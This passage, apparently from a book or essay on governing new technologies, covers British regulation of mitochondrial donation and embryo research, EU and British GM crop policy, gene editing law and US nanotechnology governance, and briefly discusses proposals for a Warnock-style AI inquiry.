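British law barred clinics from placing an egg or embryo in a woman if its DNA had been altered. In 2008, while mitochondrial donation was still under development, Parliament allowed ministers to make a later exception for serious mitochondrial disease. This would require regulations approved by both houses, but not a new Act. In 2010 researchers at Newcastle University asked the government to introduce the regulations because they expected the treatment to be ready soon.

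The government asked the HFEA to have experts review the science first. The Department of Health's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (2015) describes three reviews, in April 2011, March 2013 and June 2014. The experts found no evidence that either technique was unsafe, but in 2014 they wanted further experiments before any patient received treatment.

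The HFEA also held workshops, focus groups and an open online survey in the second half of 2012, and concluded that people would accept the treatment if it was carefully regulated. A government consultation on the draft regulations in 2014 was less informative. It drew 1,857 responses, but 83% of them simply supported or opposed the treatment, and organised campaigns had clearly prompted many of these. Only 316 dealt with the government's questions.

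The House of Commons approved the regulations on 3 February 2015 by 382 votes to 128. Three weeks later the House of Lords voted 280 to 48 against an amendment that would have stopped them (Law & Religion UK, *Mitochondrial donation approved in UK law*, 2015). They came into force on 29 October 2015, five years after Newcastle's request. In a letter to clinics that day, the regulator, the HFEA, noted that no clinic in the world had yet offered the treatment (*Introduction of new licensing and regulatory system for mitochondrial donation*, 2015).

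### Eight births

After Parliament's vote, a clinic still needed special permission from the HFEA, which also had to approve each patient and be satisfied that her child would face a significant risk of serious disease. A fourth scientific review, HFEA (2016), recommended cautious use where the inherited disease was likely to be severe or fatal and the patient had no acceptable alternative. The Newcastle programme began in 2017.

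By then a boy had been born abroad after spindle transfer. Doctors from a New York clinic, who announced the birth in 2016, had placed the embryo in his mother's uterus in Mexico, where no comparable licensing system applied. The British rules could delay treatment in Britain but could not stop doctors from offering it elsewhere.

The Newcastle team published its first results in July 2025. *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors had referred 196 women to the programme. The HFEA had approved 32 applications for pronuclear transfer and rejected none, with four still pending. Eight of the 22 women whose treatment had reached fertilisation became pregnant. Seven had given birth to eight babies, including a pair of identical twins, and the eighth woman was still pregnant.

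All eight babies were healthy at birth. Five had no detectable trace of their mother's faulty mitochondrial DNA. In the other three, it made up 5% to 16% of the mitochondrial DNA in their blood, too little to cause disease. One child later developed an abnormal heart rhythm and high levels of fat in the blood, and both responded to treatment. Another had a form of epilepsy that went away without treatment. The doctors could not tell whether the technique had contributed to either child's illness.

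These results are encouraging, but eight children are too few to reveal a rare harm, and blood and urine samples may not represent organs such as the heart well. In laboratory studies, the few mitochondria carried over from the mother multiplied until they took over in about a fifth of stem cell lines made from such embryos. Hyslop and colleagues also mention six babies born after spindle transfer for infertility, one of whom had 40% to 60% of their mitochondrial DNA from the mother. The treatment therefore reduces the risk of disease but may not remove it.

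Researchers had expected 10 to 20 families a year to use the treatment at first, rising to about 80, but the HFEA approved only about four a year. Some women could instead use genetic testing to select embryos with little faulty mitochondrial DNA, and 18 babies were born that way in the same programme. In 2026 Britain and Australia were still the only countries to regulate pronuclear transfer by law, according to the review *Current state of the art in the transmission of mitochondrial DNA*.

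### Was the caution worth the wait?

Families who carried these diseases had reason to resent the delay. When the government presented the regulations, Sarah Norcross of the Progress Educational Trust called the government's progress "frustratingly slow" in comments published by the Science Media Centre. Over five years, a woman in her late thirties could lose the chance to have a healthy child who was genetically her own.

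But politics caused only part of the delay. The experts were still asking for experiments in 2014, so Newcastle's hope of starting soon after 2010 had been too optimistic. The consultations ran alongside much of this work. Since Parliament had created the power in 2008, it needed only one vote in each house once the evidence was good enough. Other legislatures could copy this arrangement for a technology they expect.

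Another worry was that a small exception would lead to larger ones, such as parents choosing their children's traits. The 2008 power does not allow this, because it covers only serious mitochondrial disease. Only Parliament could permit changes to nuclear DNA, by amending the Act, so ministers and regulators cannot gradually extend the exception that far themselves.

The HFEA may also be too close to the clinics and scientists it oversees. In 2024 it recommended letting scientists study embryos for longer, as BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reported. It has also not refused any of the mitochondrial donation applications it has decided, but this is weak evidence of leniency because most of the women referred to Newcastle never applied, and specialists had already assessed those who did. A regulator that wants more of the work it licenses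 should not have the final say, which in Britain belongs to Parliament.

### The 14-day limit in 2026

For about 25 years the 14-day limit stopped no experiments, because embryos did not survive that long in the laboratory. Scientists reached the limit about ten years ago, and many now want to go further. Between 14 and 28 days the neural tube closes, several organs begin to form, and many congenital conditions arise. Researchers can study later development using donated tissue from miscarriages and abortions, but they know little about these two weeks.

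On 8 December 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent British ethics body, recommended raising the legal limit on embryo research from 14 days to 30. Scientists who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for each project, which the HFEA would enforce. Xu Yue (2026) writes in China Science Daily that the review took 18 months and included discussions with 110 members of the public. The reviewers also considered 56 days, but found less public support for it. The limit remains 14 days, and it is unclear whether Parliament will act.

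The Christian Institute, a campaign group, called the push to extend the limit "a moral outrage". Ben Hurlbut, the bioethicist who criticised the Asilomar conference, accepts that longer experiments would probably lead to discoveries but does not think this justifies removing an ethical boundary. Warnock herself had warned that if anyone tried to extend the limit, opponents of embryo research would use the attempt to attack the whole field, according to a newspaper article archived by News Sniffer.

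A 30-day limit would be as easy to enforce as a 14-day one, but it needs a different justification because the primitive streak appears long before day 30. The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge, whom Xu quotes, defends 30 days partly because an embryo at that stage is still far from being able to feel pain. Warnock's committee heard a similar argument and chose an earlier limit. A standard based on pain might allow even 56 days, so the fear of a slippery slope has some basis. But the limit has not moved in 36 years, and each further extension would need a public vote in Parliament.

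### A Warnock committee for AI

Several people have proposed a similar inquiry into AI. Verity Harding, a former policy chief at the AI company DeepMind, presents Warnock's work as a model in her book *AI Needs You* (2024). She argues that clear moral and legal limits encouraged investment in British life sciences. The Conservative peer Baroness Harding of Winscombe took up the idea in a House of Lords debate in January 2026, and credited Warnock with settling public opinion on what scientists ought to do (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026).

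Later that month she asked the government to set up a similar commission on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. She worried that the AI Security Institute, which studies advanced AI for the government, was examining what the technology does and neglecting what it should do. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the institute already worked with others on AI's effects on society and the economy, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026). Three days later, in a speech published by Westminster Brief, another peer praised Warnock for answering the moral question before the technology was available.

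That is true of the 14-day limit but not of IVF, which was already in use. The report did not settle the argument, since the Commons voted for Powell's bill the following year. The report's main achievement was a workable proposal that Parliament eventually made law.

Embryo research was also much easier to license than AI. In 2015 only one British centre had the skills to carry out mitochondrial donation, and the law could name particular acts, such as keeping an embryo past a certain day or placing it in a woman's uterus. Anyone with suitable computers can copy and run a published AI model, and the same model may help one person write a letter and another commit fraud. A licence for training or releasing the largest models would cover only a small number of companies, but legislators would still need a measure of a model's danger that is as easy to check as a date in a laboratory's records.

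Commercial pressure was also much weaker than it is in AI. Private clinics earned money from IVF, but nobody stood to make large profits from keeping embryos alive past 14 days, and mitochondrial donation was expected to help a few dozen families a year. AI companies have far more to lose from a delay, and their products reach users in other countries almost at once. Even a strict national law has limited reach, as the parents who went to Mexico for spindle transfer showed, and using a foreign AI model is far easier than travelling abroad for treatment.

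A Warnock-style committee on AI could have the most effect by setting limits on abilities that no system yet has. The 14-day limit was easy to adopt because no scientist had to abandon existing work and no company had a business that depended on breaking it. A limit on a product that millions of people already use would meet much stronger resistance, however carefully a committee had argued for it.

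## Genetically modified crops in Europe

European governments wrote rules for genetically modified (GM) crops before any were on sale. From 1990 a company needed approval before it could release or sell a genetically modified organism (GMO) anywhere in what is now the European Union. Britain's 1990 embryo law also came early, but it left licensing to one regulator under one parliament. Many national governments have to decide on each GM crop, and they have disagreed about the subject for thirty years.

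### From application to decision

The EU's procedure for approving a GM crop has five steps.

1. The company applies and supplies studies of the crop's safety. If the crop is for food or animal feed, the EU handles the application. If it is only for growing and industrial use, the company applies to one member state, and the case goes to the EU if other states object.
2. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific agency for food, gives an opinion on the risks to health and the environment.
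3. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a decision.
4. Officials from the member states vote on the draft in committee. A decision either way takes a qualified majority, meaning at least 55% of the states with at least 65% of the EU's population. If they reach none, an appeal committee votes again.
5. If the appeal committee also fails to reach a majority, the Commission decides alone.

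In practice, the European Commission always decided alone. Its *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015) reports that governments had never reached a qualified majority, for or against, since the current food and feed law took effect. Such deadlock is rare in other fields. In 2012, only 82 of 1,946 votes in the EU's standing committees ended without a result.

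A government can vote against a crop to please voters at home and let the Commission take the blame for approving it. The Commission has little room to refuse. Since the law bans a GMO until it is approved, the Commission must answer an application within a reasonable time. It may weigh "other legitimate factors" besides safety, but it has never found any that would justify an EU-wide ban on a product EFSA considers safe. The elected European Parliament has no vote in the procedure (LSE 2017).

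### Thirteen years for a potato

The German company BASF genetically modified a potato, Amflora, to make its starch more suitable for paper mills. The company applied for approval in August 1996 through a subsidiary in Sweden. According to BASF (2009), farmers and the starch industry, who also wanted the potato approved, estimated the potential benefit at €100–200 million a year, and the company hoped for licence income of €20–30 million.

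The EU approved no GM plants between 1998 and 2004 and changed its rules in the meantime, so BASF had to submit new applications for its GM potato in 2003 and 2005. EFSA gave favourable opinions in 2005. National officials failed to reach a majority in December 2006, and so did agriculture ministers in July 2007, according to the company's timeline in FoodIngredientsFirst's *BASF*. Ten governments voted for the potato, eleven voted against, and six abstained.

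The Commission could have approved Amflora then, but there was a dispute over an antibiotic resistance gene that the developers had used as a marker, and the Commission had learned that some of EFSA's opinions on the gene were inconsistent. It asked EFSA to explain. In June 2009 EFSA confirmed that the potato was safe, though some of its experts dissented. The Commission approved Amflora on 2 March 2010, more than thirteen years after the first application.

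Hungary sued, with support from France, Luxembourg, Austria and Poland. The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment in Case T-240/10 Hungary v Commission* (2013) annulled the approval because the Commission had not shown the national committees EFSA's new opinion before acting on it. The judges thought that governments might have voted differently if they had known how much more uncertain the scientists had become, but they did not find the potato unsafe. The ruling had little practical effect. BASF had already announced in January 2012 that it would stop selling Amflora in Europe because the market did not accept it, according to FoodNavigator's *EU court annuls Commission GM potato approval* (2013).

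The application to grow an insect-resistant maize known as 1507 in Europe was pending even longer. The maize's developers applied in 2001, and by 2012 EFSA had issued six favourable opinions, EUbusiness reported. In 2013 the General Court found that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. The Commission then sent the question to ministers, and in February 2014 five governments supported the maize, 19 opposed it and four abstained. Under the older rules that governed this application, the Commission had to approve the maize if ministers reached no qualified majority, but it did not do so. National officials voted again in January 2017, and not even a simple majority was in favour, according to *GMO cultivation* (2017), a statement by Greens/EFA, a political group that opposed approval.

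Amflora's delay had some scientific basis, since experts disagreed about the marker gene. The delay over 1507 was mostly political. Prior authorisation is supposed to hold a product back until someone has assessed it, but 1507 was still held back after assessors had reported on it six times.

### The moratorium and the trade ruling

The halt of 1998 to 2004 originated in an earlier approval. In 1994 the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy applied through France to sell Bt176, a maize that resisted insects and a weedkiller. Seven governments objected. In June 1996 thirteen of the fifteen environment ministers voted against it, one abstained and only France voted for it, as Marris and Joly recount. The Commission approved the maize that December, as the law allowed.

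Two months later France itself refused to allow cultivation of Bt176, though it permitted its sale, and the head of the expert committee that had recommended the maize resigned the next day. A new French government allowed cultivation in November 1997 but declined to sign the final papers for several other GM crops. Because their makers had also applied through France, this kept the crops out of the whole EU.

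In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain. Enough governments refused to vote for approvals to prevent a majority, and the Commission did not override them. The result was a moratorium that no law had established. It ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved imports of a GM sweetcorn after the new rules had taken effect. Food companies now had to label GM ingredients unless the GM content was accidental and no more than 0.9% of the ingredient, and many shops chose not to stock food labelled as GM.

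The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all exported GM crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had operated a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, causing "undue delay". It also found that bans in six member states were not based on a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe or object to prior authorisation as such. The ruling was binding, but the moratorium had ended two years earlier, and several of the national bans remained in place after the ruling.

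### National opt-outs

In 2010 the Commission proposed letting governments ban GM crops at home even when the EU had approved them, and the proposal became law in 2015. A government may now prohibit cultivation for reasons such as land use or farm policy, but not on grounds of health or environmental risk, which EFSA still assesses. Within months 17 member states had opted out for their whole territory, and Belgium and the United Kingdom had opted out for some of their regions.

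The Commission hoped that governments would stop blocking GM crops for the rest of the EU once they could refuse them at home. The January 2017 vote suggests that governments kept blocking them. The European Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal for similar opt-outs for GM food and feed, partly because they would have divided the EU's single market.

European farmers still grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize called MON810, which national officials approved in 1998 by ten votes to one with four abstentions. In 2013 it covered 148,660 hectares, about 1.5% of the EU's maize area, and 92% of that was in Spain. European restrictions have largely kept GM crops out of fields and shops, but the crops still enter the food chain through imported soya, which livestock eat in large amounts. In 2013 imports met more than 60% of the EU's need for plant protein, and 90% of the imports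 came from countries where most of the soya was GM.

### Britain's field trials

Britain held a lay panel on plant biotechnology in 1994, but it had little effect on policy. In the late 1990s, after GM food had become a national controversy, the government and the industry agreed that nobody would grow GM crops commercially until scientists had tested their effects on wildlife.

The farm-scale evaluations began with a pilot year in 1999. They covered four crops, each altered to survive a powerful weedkiller: beet, maize, spring oilseed rape and winter oilseed rape. Researchers used about 60 to 70 fields for each crop and divided every field in two. The farmer sowed the GM variety on one half and an ordinary variety on the other, and controlled weeds on each half in the way that suited the variety. The researchers then counted weeds, seeds and insects. Because both varieties grew in the same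 field, differences in soil, weather or the farmer's skill could not explain the results.

The results for the three spring-sown crops appeared in October 2003. The GM halves of the beet and spring rape fields had fewer butterflies, fewer weeds and fewer of the weed seeds that many farmland birds eat. GM maize was better for wildlife than ordinary maize, with more weeds and more of some insects. The winter rape results appeared in 2005 and were mostly unfavourable, with fewer of the broad-leaved weeds whose seeds birds eat in the GM crop.

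The maize result was flawed because most of the farmers had treated their ordinary maize with atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the EU was about to ban. Joe Perry and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2004 and found that the GM maize would keep most of its advantage over ordinary maize grown without atrazine. Some critics objected that the trials tested weedkillers, not genes. That is true, but the weedkiller was the reason for growing these crops, and a laboratory study of the plants alone would have missed the effect. The trials are one of the few cases in which a government measured a technology's side effects on a realistic scale before allowing its sale.

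### GM Nation

In June and July 2003 the government also sponsored a public debate called "GM Nation?", run by an independent board. The debate included about 675 meetings, from large regional events to small ones in village halls, and nearly 37,000 people returned questionnaires. Most respondents were hostile to GM crops, and 54% said they never wanted to see them grown in Britain.

The organisers knew that people with strong views were more likely to turn up, so they also recruited 77 people who had not been active on the issue. They met in ten small groups, spent two weeks looking into the subject and then met again. At the start they were less hostile than the people who had returned questionnaires, and many were undecided. As they learned more, they grew more worried about the risks but also more open to possible benefits for medicine and poor countries. The board concluded that doubts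 hardened as people learned more, but this left out their greater openness to possible benefits.

A separate survey by Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon, part of an academic team evaluating the debate, found that just over a third of the public opposed GM food, about one in eight supported it, and many had no firm view. The open meetings had therefore exaggerated how strongly people felt, although more people did oppose GM food than support it. The debate was also badly timed. The board reported in September 2003, three weeks before the first trial results, so participants had argued about effects on wildlife without the best evidence.

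On 9 March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced that the government would oppose growing GM beet and rape the way farmers had grown them in the trials. It agreed in principle to one GM maize, owned by the German company Bayer, on condition that farmers managed it as they had in the trials. Bayer's permission would expire in October 2006 unless the company produced more evidence. Three weeks after the announcement, Bayer gave up the maize, saying that the conditions made it uneconomic.

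The reviews had taken about five years, and neither was binding. Ministers followed the field results for each crop and approved the maize despite public opposition, so the trials probably influenced them more than the debate did. The approval came with conditions, and the company chose not to go ahead.

### The dispute over precaution

Supporters of these restrictions often appealed to the precautionary principle. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the weak form of the principle, that governments need not always wait for certainty before acting, is a truism. He thinks the strong form, which requires governments to prevent anything that might cause serious harm, contradicts itself. A GM crop might damage the environment, but banning it might mean more insecticide or less food for people who need it, so the principle would forbid both growing the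 crop and banning it.

Sunstein argues that people believe the precautionary principle gives them an answer because they notice vivid risks, such as new and man-made dangers, and overlook others, such as the loss of a harvest that a ban prevented. He would still keep a narrower precautionary rule for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

One reply is that the precautionary principle is about who bears the burden of proof. A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, wrote in 1998 that it should fall on the proponent of an activity. The legal scholar Noah Sachs develops this view in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011). In his version, a company that wants to sell a risky product must first show that it is acceptably safe, and if it does, the regulator lets it proceed. Drug regulators already work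 this way without being paralysed.

I think this would fully answer the charge of contradiction, because a rule about proof always gives a result, which is to hold the product back until the evidence is available.

Requiring developers to prove safety does less to answer the complaint about one-sidedness, because nobody has to prove that waiting is safe. It also leaves open how much proof is enough and who decides. EFSA judged six times that the developers of 1507 maize had met the burden of proof, but most governments still voted against approving the crop.

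The European Commission's 2000 guidance is more moderate. It recommends that precautions be proportionate and provisional, and that regulators compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting. If regulators followed it strictly, they would have to count the harm a ban might do, which would answer much of Sunstein's objection.

The two sides also disagree about how often precaution turns out to be a mistake. In the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms and judged that only four were. One was the American vaccination campaign of 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists had not yet settled the matter.

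This is good evidence that critics had called many warnings false too readily. But the 88 cases were critics' examples, not a sample of all alarms, so they do not show that only one alarm in twenty is false. False alarms are also hard to detect. If a government bans a harmless product, nobody uses it, so the evidence that it was harmless may never appear.

### What the restrictions cost

A 2014 analysis by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies of GM crops from around the world. On average, the crops raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68%, and cut pesticide use by 37%. The gains were larger in developing countries, and larger for insect-resistant crops than for herbicide-tolerant ones. European farmers, who already have good pest control, could expect smaller gains than the average.

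Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim estimated in 2022 that if Europe grew the GM crops common elsewhere, greenhouse gas emissions would fall by 33 million tonnes a year, equal to 7.5% of the EU's emissions from farming. Much of this saving depends on higher European harvests reducing the clearing of forest and grassland abroad, an effect that is hard to verify.

Non-GM feed also costs more, by about €40 a tonne under long-term contracts and up to €100 otherwise, according to industry figures cited by the Commission. The costs to Europeans seem modest for a rich region that can import what it does not grow. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg argues in *Starved for Science* (2008) that African farmers suffered more, because their governments copied European rules or feared losing European customers. African governments also had their own reasons to restrict GM crops, so Europe's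 share of the blame is uncertain.

### Gene editing and the law of 2026

The EU's regulation of gene-edited crops is a clear case of the pacing problem, in which technology develops faster than the law. The EU's main GMO law dates from 2001. In 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described CRISPR, a method of cutting DNA at a chosen place, which lets breeders make small changes without adding genes from another species. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made with such methods were GMOs under the 2001 law. National governments asked for a study in 2019, and the European Commission proposed new rules in July 2023. According to the Commission, the EU adopted them on 17 June 2026 and they will apply from 17 July 2028, sixteen years after CRISPR was described.

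The new law covers plants that breeders make with "new genomic techniques", which make targeted changes to a plant's own DNA or add genes from plants it could naturally cross with. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) sets out two categories. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding. Once officials confirm that a plant qualifies, it is exempt from most GMO rules, though its seed must carry a label. Category 2 plants have more extensive changes and still need a risk assessment and authorisation, and governments may ban their cultivation. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

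A plant that tolerates a weedkiller or makes a known insecticidal substance cannot be in category 1, however small the genetic change. This is consistent with the British trials, where the harm to wildlife came from how farmers used the crop. For other traits, the law is based on the assumption that a change that could have come from ordinary breeding needs no more scrutiny than ordinary breeding does. Opponents dispute this, and GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* reports that a coalition of plant breeders, farmers and food businesses challenged the law in court in September 2026. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2024), a since-revised review, notes that the reform also leaves out farm animals and microorganisms.

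England moved faster after Britain left the EU. An act of 2023 created a simpler route for "precision-bred" plants, whose genetic changes could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and the detailed regulations took effect on 13 November 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *UK Finalizes Precision Breeding Rules for Plants*). The regulations did not require labels on food from these plants. On 4 June 2026 the High Court held the food and feed rules unlawful (Osborne Clarke, *Food law*, 2026). Officials had wrongly told the minister that the act gave him no power to require such labels, so he had never properly considered them.

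The government kept its policy. According to *Court papers reveal Defra's secret bid*, by the anti-GM campaign group GMWatch, a farming minister who had been in office for 11 days reconsidered the decision and confirmed it after a meeting of about 15 minutes. The claimants brought a second case. The court still had to decide whether to quash the regulations, and would hear arguments in November, according to *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing* (Case, 2026).

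On 20 November 2026 Britain and the EU announced an agreement on food and farming rules. England will keep its separate system only until July 2028, when the EU's new law will apply throughout the United Kingdom, according to the British Agriculture Bureau's *EU-UK SPS Deal* (2026). Companies may keep marketing products under the English rules until October 2029, according to the biotechnologist Denis Murphy in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK-EU Sanitary and Phytosanitary (SPS) agreement*.

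## Nanotechnology and the programme called anticipatory governance

Nanotechnology is engineering at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres, or billionths of a metre. A material can have different properties at that size than in bulk, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology* (2012) explains. This difference makes nanotechnology useful, but it also means that a substance known to be harmless in bulk may be harmful as tiny particles. President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 to coordinate federal research. *Contradictory intent?* (Fisher and Mahajan, 2006) reports that federal spending on the field rose from $116 million in 1997 to $960 million in 2004.

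By then Europe had spent years arguing over genetically modified crops, and American officials did not want nanotechnology to meet the same resistance. Nanotechnology already had prominent critics. Bill Joy, a computer entrepreneur, had warned in 2000 that tiny self-copying machines might threaten human survival, and the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, asked whether the technology would be the next asbestos. Philip Bond, a senior official at the Commerce Department, gave a commercial reason for studying such worries early. "As a business proposition we must identify legitimate ethical and societal issues," he said in December 2003, six days after the president signed a law requiring such study.

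### The law of 2003

The US *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) required the federal programme to study the ethical, legal, environmental and social concerns that nanotechnology raised. It specifically mentioned enhancing human intelligence and developing artificial intelligence that exceeds it. New research centres also had to work on these concerns, and the programme was to combine this work with the laboratory research "insofar as possible". The Act also called for regular public discussions through citizens' panels, consensus conferences on the Danish model and educational events. According to the technology policy blog Technopolis (2004), the House had wanted citizens' panels, the Senate had cut them, and the final Act restored part of the provision.

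Congress authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies, but set aside no specific amount for social research or public panels. The Environmental Protection Agency was to receive less than 1% of the total.

The same Act required the programme to speed up the "deployment and application" of nanotechnology by private companies. Fisher and Mahajan argue that these instructions conflict. A study of social effects might give reasons to slow down or change direction, and the Act did not specify which instruction should then prevail. They still thought the clause on combining social and technical research could be a radical change, because it allowed social concerns to influence the technical work.

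### Assessment during research

A method for doing this already existed on paper. Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, argued that parliamentary offices usually needed a politician to ask for a study and had little contact with the laboratories where a technology took shape. They proposed that social scientists should work alongside the researchers from the start, on four tasks at the same time:

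- They would study how people had responded to similar technologies. Anyone developing artificial cells, for example, could learn from the history of organ transplants, or from the different reactions to genetic modification in medicine and in farming.
- They would map who was researching what, using publications and interviews.
- They would follow media coverage and survey the public's hopes and fears. One idea at the time was to release tiny porous crystals into the air to trap pollution. People might well object to breathing them in, and a survey could reveal this before anyone had spent much on development.
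- They would bring scientists and citizens together to discuss possible futures, then check whether the scientists changed their plans.

The last task made the method testable. The assessors would write a scenario of where a laboratory's work might lead, and citizens and scientists would revise it together. The assessors would then use interviews and diaries to record whether the research moved towards the revised scenario.

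Guston and Sarewitz thought this could be done without predicting the future. They pointed out that building codes and emergency plans reduce hurricane damage even though nobody can forecast a particular hurricane far in advance. Their approach is close to Collingridge's answer to the control dilemma, but with the corrections made even earlier. They expected difficulties because the field was already too large for a single assessment and citizens might not care about a technology that did not yet affect them.

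In 2005 the US National Science Foundation funded a Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University, directed by Guston, and a second centre at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The Arizona group called its approach anticipatory governance. Guston and Sarewitz had used that phrase in 2002 for something they considered impossible because technology is unpredictable. The new programme used it for an approach that did not require prediction. Guston (2012), in *The Pumpkin or the Tiger?*, lists its three parts as anticipation (also called foresight), public engagement, and the integration of social and natural science.

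### Foresight without forecasts

Foresight in this sense means writing several plausible scenarios and asking what people would do in each. Guston defends it against Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher who argued in 1962 that nobody can steer science because nobody can predict it. As evidence, Polanyi recalled that in January 1945, a few months before the first atomic bomb, neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a practical use for relativity.

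Guston replies that others had seen the possibility decades earlier. The chemist Frederick Soddy's writing on atomic energy in the 1900s inspired a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells that described atomic war. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932. When he thought of the nuclear chain reaction a year later, he wanted to keep it secret, because the novel had prepared him to recognise the danger, although he could not know from it what would happen.

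The example also shows that a scenario can make people think sooner about a technology without making them more likely to restrain it. In 1939 Szilard helped persuade President Roosevelt that a bomb was possible, so his early understanding contributed to the weapon's development.

Researchers in other fields have since taken up the method. *Researching the future*, a study of human genome editing, uses scenarios to bring out conflicts between values, and includes futures that perhaps nobody wants.

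### The National Citizens' Technology Forum

The programme's largest public engagement exercise, held in March 2008, was about human enhancement, meaning the use of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and brain science to improve people's abilities. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008), in *National Citizens' Technology Forum*, report that 74 people took part at six sites, in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California. The organisers recruited them through advertisements and paid each $500. The participants roughly matched the national population but were somewhat more liberal and better educated.

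The forum adapted the Danish consensus conference to a much larger country. Participants read a 61-page briefing and met in their local groups for a weekend. They then joined the other sites for nine two-hour online sessions, some with experts, and met locally for a second weekend to write their recommendations. Each site wrote its own report, so the organisers could compare six panels that had heard the same evidence.

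The six panels agreed on much in their reports. All doubted that existing regulation was adequate and wanted better public information. Five wanted research on treating disease to come before research on enhancement, and five called for fair access and for safety monitoring. Four wanted ethicists to have a formal role in decisions, and three insisted on a right to refuse enhancement. This agreement is better evidence of what informed citizens would say than a single panel's report, although the panels were not fully independent because their members had talked online.

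Questionnaires before and after the forum showed that participants had become more cautious. The share who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits would exceed the risks fell from 82% to 66%, a change of about a dozen people. The share who thought the government should guarantee access to enhancements that most people could not afford rose from 57% to 63%. Support for publicly funded research fell but remained strong. According to Participedia's *National Citizens' Technology Forum (USA)* (2011), 55% of participants had no opinion on these technologies beforehand and 3% had none afterwards.

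Officials did little with the results. The organisers presented them to policymakers, researchers and journalists in Washington in late 2008, and Guston arranged a briefing for the congressional nanotechnology caucus on 9 March 2009. The Colorado participants wrote an open letter asking their representatives to listen. But *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, a later book chapter, notes that the forum had no formal connection to any decision, although recruiters had told participants that its purpose was to advise policymakers. Participedia judges the forum's effect on policy to have been "probably minimal".

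The participants seem to have noticed this, since they left more confident in their own ability to discuss such subjects but less inclined to believe that policymakers listen to people like them. That is a poor result for an exercise meant to build public trust, and it might not have happened if one agency had promised to answer the recommendations.

### Social scientists in the laboratory

Erik Fisher, who had written about the conflict in the 2003 Act, tried integration in practice. In the mid-2000s he spent long periods in the University of Colorado engineering laboratory run by Roop Mahajan, his co-author. He attended meetings and regularly asked the researchers what had prompted the decisions they were making, what they were taking into account, what else they could do, and what might follow from each choice. Fisher called this "midstream modulation" because it comes after the decision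 to fund research but before anyone regulates a product.

He reported practical changes, including a different catalyst for making carbon nanotubes, a new arrangement of equipment and safer disposal of materials. No official had ordered them. The questions had led researchers to examine choices they would otherwise have made by habit.

In 2009 Fisher began a larger project, again with money from the National Science Foundation. Ten doctoral students each studied two laboratories, usually in different countries, for about twelve weeks at a time, and they too reported some changes in laboratory practice. CNS-ASU, the Arizona centre, said in its annual report that one of its achievements was showing that contact with social scientists can lead researchers to "more reflexive decisions".

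The evidence on small choices is encouraging. A catalyst is cheap to replace during an experiment and may be expensive to replace once a factory depends on it, so the experimental stage is a good time to ask about it. But the hosts had agreed to take part, and Mahajan was unusually sympathetic. The Colorado changes also concerned how to do an experiment, not whether to do it. A laboratory whose funding or reputation depended on a risky line of research would probably be much harder to influence with questions.

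### Products and rules

While the forum discussed enhancements that mostly did not exist, shops were selling simpler nanotechnology. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group in Washington, kept an inventory of consumer products whose makers claimed to use it. The list had 54 products in 2005, about 600 by the time of the forum and more than 1,800 by 2015. Many were ordinary goods such as sunscreens, sports equipment and clothes treated with silver particles to kill bacteria. The inventory relied on manufacturers' claims, so it included some exaggerated ones and missed products whose makers did not mention nanotechnology. About half the entries in 2015 did not identify the nanomaterial.

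Binding rules came more slowly. Berkeley, California, was an early exception, making its own rules as Cambridge had for recombinant DNA. In December 2006 it required businesses that made or used engineered nanoparticles to report what they knew about the hazards. The European Union adopted a cosmetics law in 2009 that required labels on nanomaterials from July 2013, and France began requiring companies to declare nanomaterials in 2013. The US Environmental Protection Agency had set conditions for some individual materials, such as carbon nanotubes, but did not issue a general reporting rule until January 2017. Requirements specific to nanomaterials under the EU's main chemicals law took effect in 2020.

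Most of these rules required information but not prior approval of products. The American reporting rule came more than 13 years after Congress asked for early study of nanotechnology's effects. There is little evidence that the Arizona programme led to any of these rules.

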